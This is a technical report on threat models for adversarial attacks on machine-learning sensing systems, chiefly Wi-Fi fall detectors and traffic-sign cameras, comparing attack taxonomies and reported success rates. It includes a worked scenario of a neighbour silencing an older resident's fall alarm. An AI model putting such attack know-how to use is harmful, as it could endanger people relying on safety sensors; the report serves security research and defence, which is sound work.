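# Threat models for machine-learning sensing systems: what attackers want, know and can reach, and how digital attacks differ from physical ones

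## What does a threat model of a learned sensing system state?

A learned sensing system is a sensor together with a trained model that interprets what the sensor measures. Examples include a car's camera with the neural network that picks out road signs in its pictures, and a Wi-Fi router with the software that works out from its radio signals whether somebody is moving about the house. A person who chooses the input carefully can often make the trained model give a wrong answer, sometimes with a change too small for anyone to notice. Researchers call the study of this weakness adversarial machine learning. They describe each attack with a threat model, a short written statement, sometimes including a formula, of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and may change.

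Many of the cases in this report involve Wi-Fi sensing, which is now a consumer product. In August 2026 the American cable company Comcast began offering motion detection to home customers with its newer routers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The feature is opt-in and detects movement from changes in the radio signals between the router and other devices in the home.

### From an event to an answer

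Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, describe sensing as a chain of steps. They built it for radio, but it fits cameras, radar and LiDAR (ranging by laser) equally well:

X —π→ Y —μ→ M —Φ→ z —g→ X̂

X is a physical event, for instance a person falling. Physics (π) carries the event to the sensor as a signal Y. The sensor (μ) turns Y into recorded numbers, the measurement M. Processing (Φ) extracts features z, such as the speed of a movement, and the inference step g turns the features into an inferred event X̂: "fall" or "no fall". If all goes well, X̂ matches X. (Kortz and colleagues write ε for the measurement step and f for the features. The attack literature needs both letters for other things, so μ and z replace them here.)

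An attacker can interfere at any arrow, but who can reach each arrow varies greatly. The first is in a living room or on a public road, while the last two run on a computer, behind whatever protects it. A system with a single sensor has no second way to measure X that it could use to check Y.

### A fall detector and a sign reader

Take a Wi-Fi fall detector in the home of an older person who lives alone. A transmitter and a receiver stand some metres apart. Every Wi-Fi packet carries a preamble, a stretch of signal whose content the receiver knows in advance, so the receiver can compare what the transmitter sent with what arrived. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition*, give the relation, which in simplified letters is

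r = Hs + n

where s is the known preamble, r the received signal, n noise, and H what the room did to the signal on the way. The receiver estimates H for every packet anyway, because it has to undo the distortion before it can recover the data. Engineers call the estimate channel state information, or CSI. It has a separate value for each of the many narrow frequencies, or subcarriers, into which Wi-Fi divides its band, and each value has an amplitude (how strongly the signal came through) and a phase (how far its wave has shifted).

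A moving body changes H because the signal reaches the receiver along many paths at once: straight across, off the walls, off the furniture, off the person. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a survey of radio sensing, write the value at frequency ν as a sum over N paths:

H(ν) = Σᵢ αᵢ e^(−j2πντᵢ), i = 1, …, N

Here αᵢ is the strength of path i, τᵢ is the time the signal takes to travel it, and the exponential (j is the square root of −1) turns that time into a phase. Waves add up when they arrive in step and cancel when they arrive out of step. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is six centimetres, so a path that grows by three centimetres can go from reinforcing the others to cancelling them. The walls don't move, but a falling person changes the length of several paths within half a second, which makes the amplitudes change sharply.

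A fall also happens in stages. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Cross-Domain WiFi Fall Detection via Physics-Driven Attention-Enhanced Transformers*, divide it into unsteadiness, a descent of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the impact, and a long stillness. Their detector takes CSI in five-second windows, long enough to capture the sequence, at 1,000 packets a second on 90 streams (three receiving branches with 30 subcarriers each). It then reduces the number of time steps eightfold, so the neural network receives a grid of 625 time steps by 90 streams, in which the descent occupies some 40 to 60 steps. Wang and colleagues trained the network on labelled recordings to distinguish grids that contain falls from grids that do not. Walls and furniture shape H whether or not anybody moves, so a network trained in one room may learn to recognise that room instead of the fall. They therefore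 designed theirs to suppress the static part of H, and they report 98.8 percent accuracy in rooms absent from the training data.

Amritha, Rahman and colleagues (2026) describe a much simpler detector in *A Proof-of-Concept Study of Wi-Fi Channel State Information-Based Fall Detection*. They recorded CSI amplitudes between two cheap Wi-Fi devices, filtered out noise, rescaled each recording to a common mean and spread, computed features that describe how the signal varies over time and frequency, and used software to choose a classifier. The detector only had to distinguish falls from walks. In testing, it correctly classified all 13 walks and 14 of the 16 falls. It missed the other two falls without any attack, so any count of successful attacks on a detector like this has to be compared with how many falls it misses when nobody is attacking it. Sixteen falls are too few to estimate that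 rate precisely.

The other running example is a camera that reads traffic signs for a car. Light travels from the sign to the lens (π), the image chip records a grid of pixels (μ), and one neural network usually does both the feature extraction and the inference (Φ and g). *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes two outcomes an attacker might want, hiding a real sign or making the system report one that is not there. An important difference for attacks is that anyone can look at an altered picture and judge whether the change shows, whereas the fall detector's grid of CSI means very little to the eye even when unaltered.

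### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an input that somebody designed specifically to force an erroneous output from a machine-learning system. Most work adds that the input should differ only slightly from an ordinary one. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, state the usual condition for radio, and it serves for images too:

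f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- x is the clean input, which in the chain is the measurement M.
- f is the software that comes after the measurement, Φ and g taken together, so f(x) is the system's answer.
- y is the correct answer.
- δ is the perturbation, a set of numbers with the same shape as x, one change for each entry.
- ‖δ‖ is a single number for the overall size of the change.
- ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use.

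In words: the attacker adds a change no larger than the budget, and the answer comes out wrong.

Small changes to the input x can cause an error because their effects add up. The attacker estimates whether raising or lowering each entry of x would push the model towards an error, then changes every entry slightly in that direction. Changing one entry has almost no effect, but the grid in Wang and colleagues' detector has 56,250 entries. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel, so testing with random noise reveals little about how the model would withstand an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

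The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or ordinary geometric distance. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, uses the standard budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.0 for ℓ2, which suit pixel values from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker shift every colour value by up to four steps out of 255. The ℓ2 budget allows one black pixel to turn white, a change of size 1.7 that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. But on a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the ℓ2 budget forbids shifting every value by four steps, a change of ℓ2 size about 6. A model that withstands one budget may therefore still fail under the other. For this reason, the paper tests its models, which were trained against ℓ∞ changes only, on other norms and on everyday damage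 such as blur and snow.

Radio researchers often state the budget as a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the energy of the perturbation relative to that of the clean signal, in decibels. At a PSR of −20 dB, the perturbation has one percent of the clean signal's energy. People can't see radio signals, so researchers commonly judge whether a change is small enough by checking that the Wi-Fi connection still works. Large changes can pass this test. In a live demonstration, Kim and colleagues perturbed only the preamble, not the data, at −4 dB, or about 40 percent of the clean signal's energy, and 99.7 percent of packets still got through.

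Papers differ on what counts as a successful attack. Han and colleagues require a changed answer, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), whereas Gopalakrishnan and Hailes require a wrong one. Amritha and colleagues' detector already answers "walk" for two of its sixteen falls, so an attacker who does nothing (δ = 0) succeeds on those two under the wrong-answer rule. Under the changed-answer rule, an attacker who accidentally turns one of them into a correct alarm also succeeds. Researchers can avoid both problems by counting only inputs that the model gets right without an attack, though Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies.

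### The four parts of the statement

The condition defines success and limits the size of the change, but it doesn't specify how the attacker finds δ or gets it into the system. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that a threat model should cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, uses the same headings and adds the stage of learning at which the attack takes place. For sensing, it helps to split capabilities into access and permitted change, because an attacker may know every parameter of a model but have no way to alter its input.

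A threat model states the attacker's objective, knowledge, access and permitted change. A targeted attack must produce a particular output chosen by the attacker, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, and gray-box covers the range between them. A digital attack changes data after the sensor has recorded it, whereas a physical attack changes the scene, the signal or the sensor's response, so that the sensor itself records the altered data. The permitted change is set by the budget ε and any other limit on the attacker, such as that a driver must not notice anything odd about a road sign.

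The above applies to attacks on a model that has finished training. Poisoning the training data is a separate threat model, and a defence against one kind of attack may not help against the other, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes.

Assumptions about an attacker's access deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. To change CSI digitally, an attacker needs access to the device that computes it, an assumption Kim and colleagues call impractical because the estimate never leaves the receiver. Kortz and colleagues describe a different attacker, who uses a "physical deepfake" to make a receiver record an event that never happened. This attacker can enter the room, place a programmable reflector there and overhear the radio traffic, but cannot read or modify the receiver's estimates and does not know how the software interprets them. An attacker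 can also have a benign purpose, as in Kim and colleagues' work, where a home router protects people from a device that monitors their activities without consent.

For somebody who wants the fall detector to stay silent, a threat model might run:

- Objective: when the resident falls, the detector answers "no fall".
- Knowledge: the attacker knows that the home has a Wi-Fi fall detector, but not the model's parameters or its training data.
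- Access: the attacker can transmit radio signals from next door, but cannot enter the home or log in to the detector.
- Permitted change: the household's Wi-Fi must go on working, and the detector must not raise false alarms that would prompt somebody to inspect it.

Without the last line, crude jamming would qualify, although a family that lost its internet would soon investigate. If the access line allowed the attacker to edit the CSI inside the detector, the attacker would not need a radio. But an attacker with that much control could probably suppress the alarm directly, and would have little use for an adversarial example.

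### Why "robust" needs an attacker

A manufacturer who announces that a fall detector "is robust" has not made a claim that a test could refute. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of defence is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker without limits can tamper with the model's weights. Critics must also test the defence within its stated threat model if they want to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, an attack that stays within an ℓ∞ limit instead does not refute that claim, though it may reveal something useful about the defence.

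The evidence needed to refute a claim also depends on the claim's type. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) separates empirical claims from certified ones. An empirical claim might be that a model kept 80 percent accuracy under a set of attacks within the budget. One more successful attack does not contradict it, since the figure already allows for failures. A certified claim holds that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer for a given input, so a single counterexample refutes it. Both kinds of claim apply only within their budget.

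An attack's success rate also depends on the threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing rates across threat models or objectives. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which tested models that compare satellite or aerial images over time, notes that even two evaluations with the same budget can represent materially different risks. Its attacks did much worse when they were built on one model and tried on another. This is weak evidence of safety, because the experiments did not include stronger stand-in models or queries to the target.

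Researchers disagree more over how much a laboratory failure tells us about real attacks. Carlini and colleagues concede that a model that resists small, norm-bounded changes may not resist realistic attacks, but they think a model that fails against such changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That looks too strong for sensing systems, because a model can fail against changes that no transmitter could produce. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that attack success on CSI models fell drastically once they required perturbations to respect the physics of radio signals.

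A testable claim about the fall detector would be that it still raises the alarm for nine falls in ten when an attacker who does not know the model transmits from the next flat at a PSR of at most −10 dB. A laboratory could check this by having volunteers fall onto mattresses.

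## How do the main taxonomies divide attacks, and where do they disagree?

Two groups of researchers classify attacks on learned sensing systems, and they began with different problems. Machine-learning researchers started from spam filters and ask how an input can make a trained model err. Sensor-security researchers ask how a physical signal can make a sensor report something false. So a laboratory that wanted to test the fall detector against a transmitter in the next flat would have to look up earlier attacks of that kind under several names.

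Both failures can end in the wrong action, but they happen at different steps in the chain from event to answer. When a stop sign has a sticker on it, the camera still takes an accurate picture of the sign and the sticker. The measurement M is sound, and the error occurs in the neural network. A laser whose brightness follows a recording of speech can make a microphone report words that nobody spoke. *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, a 2020 survey by Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, gives the example of LightCommands, an attack that worked on voice assistants from 110 metres away. In this case M is already false when it reaches the speech recogniser, which transcribes the words correctly.

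### From spam filters to stop signs

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, extended a scheme of 2006 that sorts attacks on three axes:

- Influence: a causative attacker tampers with training, while an exploratory attacker only exploits the finished model.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets something harmful past the model, while an availability attack makes the model block harmless things.
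- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a wide class of inputs.

Two choices on each of the three axes give eight classes. A spammer who rewords one chosen message until the filter lets it through is running a targeted, exploratory integrity attack.

The scheme suits the filters it came from. Barreno and colleagues considered only models that classify inputs as harmful or harmless, so they could link integrity attacks to missed detections and availability attacks to false alarms. They had no axis for what the attacker knows and assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm, reasoning that it is safer to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one.

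Image-recognition networks have many possible answers, so Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, graded the attacker's goals. The mildest is to lower the model's confidence in its answer, and the next is to cause any wrong answer. In "targeted misclassification", the attacker produces any input, perhaps meaningless speckle, that the model assigns to a chosen class. In "source/target misclassification", the attacker makes the model assign a specific input to a chosen class. With an activity recogniser, targeted misclassification might mean getting static classified as a fall, while source/target misclassification might mean getting a real fall classified as a "walk".

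Papernot and colleagues also ranked attackers on five levels, which they called capabilities although the levels mostly describe knowledge. The levels range from an attacker who has the training data and the whole network down to one who has only collected some inputs and the model's outputs for them. Their own attack required the network's architecture and weights but not its training data. It made the network classify a handwritten digit as any other chosen digit 97 percent of the time while changing about 4 percent of the pixels. They mention altered stop signs as a danger to driverless cars, but their scheme does not cover how the alteration gets in front of the camera.

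In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) separated two ideas that "targeted" had come to cover. Attack specificity concerns which inputs the model should get wrong, for example one particular user's or anybody's. Error specificity concerns whether the model should give a chosen wrong answer or any wrong answer. They warn in a footnote that some researchers use "targeted" for the choice of error, and they decline to follow that usage. In the literature on adversarial examples, however, a targeted attack now usually means one with a chosen output.

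They also wrote the attacker's knowledge as a list. With two letters changed to avoid clashes, it is

θ = (D, R, A, w)

where D is the training data, R the set of features the model works on, A the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A hat marks a part that the attacker has to replace with a substitute. A white-box attacker has (D, R, A, w), a typical gray-box attacker has (D̂, R, A, ŵ), and a black-box attacker has (D̂, R̂, Â, ŵ). Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something, since anybody attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels. That consolation is weaker for radio. The fall detector's neighbour may have no idea whether the model receives amplitudes, phases or speeds computed from them.

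*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) divides attacks into digital and physical. It defines a digital attack as one in which the attacker chooses the exact numbers that enter the model, for instance by uploading a doctored image file. In a physical attack, the attacker places objects in front of a camera or plays sounds to a microphone. This gives the attacker less precise control over what the sensor records, because angle, distance, light and background noise all affect the result. The paper reports on a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. The contest was wholly digital, and the organisers ran every attack program on a set of images and fed the results to every defence. The paper notes that most attacks in the literature at the time were both digital and white-box.

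### NIST's scheme

NIST once had an axis of this sort too. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft for public comment, sorted attacks by target: the physical domain of sensors and actuators, the digital representation of the data, or the model. It kept Papernot and colleagues' four goals but moved them to a separate heading, "consequences", because the result of an attack depends on the defences as well as on the attacker's intent. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with a document whose current edition (Vassilev and colleagues, 2025) has no such axis.

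For predictive models, the kind in most sensing systems, Vassilev and colleagues recognise three objectives. An attacker may want to disrupt other people's access to the system (availability breakdown), make it produce predictions that serve the attacker (integrity violation), or extract information about the model or its training data (privacy compromise). They then list six capabilities:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or alters training samples.
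- Model control: the attacker changes the model's parameters.
- Testing data control: the attacker adds perturbations to the inputs of the deployed model.
- Label limit: the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training samples. (This is an odd member of the list, since it takes a power away.)
- Source code control: the attacker modifies the learning software or a library it relies on.
- Query access: the attacker submits inputs and sees the model's answers.

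The remaining headings are the attacker's knowledge (white-box, gray-box or black-box) and the stage of learning.

The category "testing data control" would cover both an intruder who edits CSI inside the fall detector and a neighbour who transmits from the next flat. But the neighbour does not control the data directly. They can only send a signal, and cannot be sure that it will arrive in a useful form.

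Vassilev and colleagues discuss physical attacks under several headings. They treat "physically realizable attacks", such as printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition and stickers that fool a road-sign classifier, as a type of white-box evasion. A technique for making adversarial examples keep working when the viewing angle changes comes under transferability. Masks and wigs come under evasion in the real world, where they report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, presumably by people who did not have the company's model weights. They also cite demonstrations from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but these all concern security software such as malware detectors.

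They also group LiDAR with images, along with infrared and a form of radar imaging. This grouping is reasonable for computing a perturbation, since a LiDAR scan can be a grid of numbers, just like a photograph. But it hides a difference in access: a LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return, so an attacker can send it a false return, and an ordinary camera has no equivalent weakness. Their list of common kinds of data doesn't include Wi-Fi CSI.

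### The sensor-security line

Security conferences use "SoK", short for systematization of knowledge, for papers that organise a field, and three of the works here begin their titles with it. Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, published in 2020, describe a sensor as a row of components: one that turns the physical stimulus into an electrical signal, then amplifiers and filters, then a converter that produces numbers. In changed letters, component i does this:

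uᵢ₊₁ = tᵢ(uᵢ, nᵢ)

Each component takes the signal uᵢ and some noise nᵢ and passes on uᵢ₊₁. An attacker adds deliberate noise at one or more components to get the final number they want. Yan and colleagues found that a chain of five or fewer basic steps could describe many attacks on very different sensors. This description doesn't include the trained model, because the row of components ends where the signal becomes numbers.

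They allow the attacker two objectives, which are denial of service, where the sensor yields no usable measurements, and spoofing, where it yields believable but false ones. They leave out attacks on privacy, attacks on the digital transmission of sensor data, and changes to the thing the sensor is measuring. A hairdryer pointed at a thermometer raises the reading, but the air around the thermometer really is hot, so the reading is correct. By this reasoning, a sticker on a stop sign is also out of scope. So is a fake finger on a fingerprint reader, an attack that Biggio and Roli count among the forerunners of adversarial machine learning.

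In *Taxonomy and challenges of out-of-band signal injection attacks and defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen surveyed attacks that use a signal the sensor was not designed to measure. They wanted to give a scattered literature a common vocabulary. Yan and colleagues' scope is wider because it also includes signals of the expected type, such as infrared light aimed at a LiDAR.

Panoff and colleagues tried to describe both traditions in one vocabulary. They divide attacks into three stages. Reception attacks use the route by which the sensor normally receives information, perception attacks change how the system interprets what it receives, and projection attacks interfere with communication inside the system or take control of the sensor. The attacker's aim can be spoofing, jamming or "sleuthing" (stealing information), but they list sleuthing only for projection attacks. They put adversarial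 examples in the perception stage, in a separate category called "algorithmic attacks". They also put the laser attack on the microphone in that stage, as a "sensor exploit", but they count a laser attack on a LiDAR as a reception attack. Yan and colleagues put both laser attacks in a single class.

The two traditions separate again in Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a paper for the NDSS 2026 security conference. They sort attackers' goals into denial of service, spoofing and snooping, which they match to availability, integrity and confidentiality. They sort sensor weaknesses by physics. An out-of-range weakness involves the right type of signal at the wrong strength or frequency, and a cross-field weakness involves the wrong type of signal. They exclude physical adversarial examples on the ground that these exploit no weakness of the sensor. The exclusion follows from their definition,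 but they file these examples under "cyber-domain security", an odd label for attacks that can use a physical object such as a sticker. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, include several of the same researchers and continue this line with a survey of deliberate electromagnetic interference.

### What the radio-sensing survey counts

Han and colleagues begin by separating two threat models, one for attacks on a radio-sensing system and one for attacks that use radio sensing, as when a burglar uses Wi-Fi signals to find out whether a house is empty. None of the other schemes makes this distinction so plainly.

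Their table of attacks on systems that recognise human activities has nine rows, each marked as targeted or untargeted, white-box or black-box, and digital or physical. Five are digital and four are physical. All nine are marked as untargeted, and four of those are also marked as targeted. Three are white-box only (all of them digital), four are black-box only, and two are both.

The counts below put a row into every combination that its ticks allow, so a single row can appear up to four times.

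| Objective and knowledge | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, white-box | 4 | 1 |
| Untargeted, black-box | 2 | 4 |
| Targeted, white-box | 1 | 1 |
| Targeted, black-box | 1 | 3 |

Every combination of categories has at least one attack if an attack counts under each category ticked for it, but several are empty if it counts only under its exact set of ticks: no attack is targeted only, no attack is both digital and physical, and no physical attack is white-box only. The targeted digital entries all come from one paper, by Xie and co-authors, on millimetre-wave radar. Han and colleagues tick it as both white-box and black-box, but describe it in their text only as black-box. If the text is right, no attack is targeted, white-box and digital, even by the looser count.

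That gap reflects which experiments radio researchers have chosen to run more than how secure the systems are. An attacker who has the model's weights and can edit its input has the easiest job of all. Kurakin and colleagues note that a white-box attack on an image classifier, repeated for enough steps, almost always produces the class the attacker chose.

Han and colleagues' table also loses information by reducing each attack to three ticks. For example, Liu and co-authors jammed Wi-Fi packets at chosen moments to mislead an activity recogniser. Han and colleagues describe the untargeted version as black-box and the targeted version as gray-box, but their table has no gray-box column, so both are marked black-box. The table also includes a label-flipping attack, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. This attack is listed among attacks on finished models because the table has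 no column for influence, the first axis in Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy. Without the label-flipping attack, the table has four digital attacks and four physical ones.

Their table for car radar uses different columns, separating jamming from spoofing but not digital attacks from physical ones. It lists every spoofing attack as targeted and every jamming attack as untargeted, so the objective column adds no information beyond the attack type.

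### One attack in ten schemes

Suppose the neighbour trains a surrogate model on recordings of other people's falls and transmits a perturbation so that the detector outputs "no fall" whenever the resident falls. The neighbour has never seen the detector's outputs. The last column of this table gives the attack's category in each scheme.

| Taxonomy | Axes | What it omits | The neighbour's attack |
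|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Influence, violation, specificity | Knowledge; models with more than two answers; digital/physical | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate (any fall will do) |
| Papernot and colleagues | Four goals, five levels of knowledge | Attacks on training; digital/physical | Source/target misclassification; nearest to the "training data" level |
| Biggio and Roli | Violation, attack specificity, error specificity, knowledge, influence, constraints on changes | Digital/physical | Integrity, targeted (one household), specific error, zero knowledge, evasion |
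| Kurakin and colleagues | Outcome, knowledge, digital/physical | Attacks on training; privacy | Targeted, black box without probing, physical |
| Tabassi and colleagues | Target, technique, knowledge, consequence | Limits on what the attacker may change | Physical domain, evasion, black box, source-target misclassification |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Stage, objective, capability, knowledge | Digital/physical | Deployment stage, integrity, testing data control, black-box |
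| Yan and colleagues | Objective, steps through the sensor | The trained model; privacy; changes to the thing measured | Spoofing, like a laser aimed at a LiDAR |
| Panoff and colleagues | Stage, type, aim | Knowledge | Algorithmic spoofing by its method, a reception attack by its route |
| Xiao and colleagues | Goal, physical weakness | Physical adversarial examples | Out of scope |
| Han and colleagues | Objective, knowledge, digital/physical | Gray-box; a column for attacks on training | Targeted, black-box, physical |

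The detector has only two possible outputs, so any error on a fall is the error the neighbour wants. "Untargeted" would therefore fit as well as "targeted" in the rows for Kurakin and colleagues and for Han and colleagues.

### What the disagreements cost

Some of the disagreements are only about terminology, and a reader can resolve them by checking how each paper describes its experiment. "Targeted" causes the most confusion. Han and colleagues define targeted attacks as ones that make the model misclassify specific activities, which is close to Barreno and colleagues' sense. A few paragraphs later, they use the word for Liu and co-authors' attack, which makes the model classify one activity as a designated other. Adding up the "targeted attacks" from several surveys therefore combines different kinds of attack.

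"White-box" is used nearly as inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues' general definition requires the attacker to know the training data, and they call an attacker who lacks only that data gray-box. But in their discussion of white-box evasion, knowing the architecture and parameters is enough. Papernot and colleagues' attack on handwritten digits is therefore gray-box by the first definition and white-box by the second. An attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and can query the model, is gray-box for Vassilev and colleagues and black-box for Kurakin and colleagues. In Han and colleagues' discussion of car radar, "white-box" means knowing how the radar shapes and times its pulses, which involves no trained model.

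The taxonomies also use different terms for the same harm. If the neighbour caused false alarms night after night until the family switched the detector off, Barreno and colleagues would call it an attack on availability. Yan and colleagues would call each false alarm spoofing, and under Vassilev and colleagues' definitions it is an integrity violation, since the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Liu and co-authors' jamming resembles denial of service because packets go missing, but its result resembles that of an integrity attack.

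Vassilev and colleagues discuss "physically realizable attacks" under white-box evasion, but such attacks don't always require full knowledge of the model. Han and colleagues' table marks all four physical attacks on activity recognition as black-box. A reader who relied on the heading alone could easily conclude, wrongly, that a manufacturer who keeps the model's weights secret has dealt with physical attacks.

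Differences in scope are the most harmful, because even a careful reader can't learn from a survey about an attack it leaves out. A car maker who followed only Yan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues could shield every circuit in the camera and still have no plan for stickers. The machine-learning schemes, conversely, can miss attacks on the sensor itself. A laboratory that scored attacks on a voice assistant by counting the speech recogniser's transcription errors would record LightCommands as a complete failure, even though the assistant carried out the attacker's orders.

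## Does the attacker want one particular output or any error?

Someone attacking an activity recogniser may need it to report one particular activity (a targeted attack) or may accept any mistake (an untargeted attack). The choice affects how hard the attack is and what its success rate means.

### The two objectives as formulas

Both objectives use a loss function, which measures how badly the model's answer fits a given label. A classifier computes a score Zᵢ for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities:

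pᵢ = e^(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ)

The usual loss for a label k is L(x, k) = −ln pₖ. It is close to zero when the model is confident in k, and large when the model gives k little probability. Training lowers the loss on correct labels by adjusting the model. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the input:

untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

targeted: choose δ to minimise L(x + δ, t), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

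Here y is the correct label, as before, and t is the wrong label that the attacker has chosen.

*Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the untargeted form with a fixed ℓ∞ budget, which yields a success rate. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for the smallest δ that causes any error, f(x + δ) ≠ y, or a particular output, f(x + δ) = t, and this search yields a distance.

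### Why a chosen label is usually harder to reach

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into decision regions, one for each class. An untargeted attacker only has to push x across the nearest border of its region, while a targeted attacker has to move x into the region of t, which may be much further away.

Suppose an activity recogniser knows three classes and gives a real fall the scores 5 for "fall", 4 for "walk" and 1 for "sit". The attacker can make two independent changes to the input. Each unit of change a raises the "walk" score by one point, each unit of change b raises the "sit" score by one point, and neither affects anything else. (Real models are less tidy.)

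| Change | Size | Fall | Walk | Sit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Fall |
| a = 1.1 | 1.1 | 5 | 5.1 | 1 | Walk |
| b = 1.1 | 1.1 | 5 | 4 | 2.1 | Fall |
| b = 4.1 | 4.1 | 5 | 4 | 5.1 | Sit |

With a budget of 2, the untargeted attack and a targeted attack aimed at "walk" both succeed, but a targeted attack aimed at "sit" fails. Any change that produces the chosen wrong label also produces a wrong label, so for a single input and a given budget, the best untargeted attack always does at least as well as the best targeted one. How much harder the targeted attack is depends on the target. In this example, producing "walk" requires no larger a budget than producing an arbitrary error.

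An untargeted attacker who simply maximises the loss will also push the classifier towards "walk", without having chosen that output. The scores correspond to probabilities of 72 percent for "fall", 27 percent for "walk" and 1 percent for "sit", and a slight rise in the "walk" score increases the loss on "fall" about twenty times as fast as the same rise in the "sit" score.

Li and colleagues work with gaps between scores instead of probabilities, following an earlier method by Carlini and Wagner. For a targeted attack the gap is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, which is 4 for "sit" and 1 for "walk" in the example. For an untargeted attack it is the correct class's score minus the best of the rest, again 1. The attacker tries to bring the gap below zero while keeping δ small. (The untargeted formula in the paper has a minus sign that would reward correct answers,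 presumably a misprint.)

### Both attacks on one Wi-Fi system

Li and colleagues tried both objectives on the same models. Their attacker controls the Wi-Fi transmitter's software and makes it send a slightly altered preamble. The receiver still compares what arrives with the standard preamble, so the alteration ends up in the CSI. The attacker cannot know whether the person is about to walk or squat, so a single δ, called a universal perturbation, has to work for every activity. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-Based Human Activity Recognition*, also combined a universal perturbation with a chosen output, but against millimetre-wave radar.

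Li and colleagues had 35 volunteers (15 in an apartment, 15 in an office and 5 on a balcony) kick, push, raise their arms, sit, squat and walk. One neural network recognised the activity and another recognised the person. The attacker knew both networks fully and could use a perturbation of up to 5 percent of the signal's size. Li and colleagues call this limit a PSR, but they compare ℓ2 norms rather than energies, so in decibels as defined earlier it is −26 dB. They added the perturbation to recorded CSI in the digital test and transmitted it while the volunteers moved in the over-the-air test.

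| Task and objective | No attack | Digital | Over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, untargeted | 3% | 89.83% | Not reported |
| Activity, targeted | 0.58% | Nearly 100% | 90.47% |
| Person, untargeted | 5% | 86.33% | Not reported |
| Person, targeted | 1.02% | 98.63% | 83.83% |

The targeted attack did better than the untargeted one in the digital tests, the opposite of what the geometry suggests. Li and colleagues point to their definition of untargeted success, which is the model's accuracy without an attack minus its accuracy under attack. The untargeted success rate for activities therefore cannot exceed the model's clean accuracy of 96.57 percent.

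That explains only part of the gap. Some 6.4 percent of the perturbed activity samples kept their correct label, so 93.6 percent were wrong, still short of nearly 100. The universal perturbation probably accounts for much of the rest. A δ that turns every activity into "walk" is a perfect targeted attack because the targeted success rate leaves out real walks. (If it included them, the rate with no attack would be near 17 percent instead of 0.58.) As an untargeted attack, the same δ fails on every real walk, so with six equally common activities it would succeed only 83 percent of the time. Unlike a targeted attack, a universal untargeted perturbation has to push samples of all six activities out of their correct regions at once.

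Untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones when the attacker works on one input at a time, but a table of results for universal attacks can easily show the opposite.

The over-the-air success rates for activities were similar in the three places, between 88 and 92 percent. The rates for identities varied more. In the apartment, attempts to make the network report one particular volunteer succeeded just over 60 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to people of similar build, whose CSI also looks similar. This explanation is plausible, because a perturbation that narrowly misses one person's decision region may land in that of someone similar. Having fewer labels did not guarantee a higher success rate. The five-person balcony had the lowest rate, 77.9 percent, against 84.56 in the apartment and 89.03 in the office, even though a random guess hits the target 20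 percent of the time with five people and 6.7 percent with fifteen.

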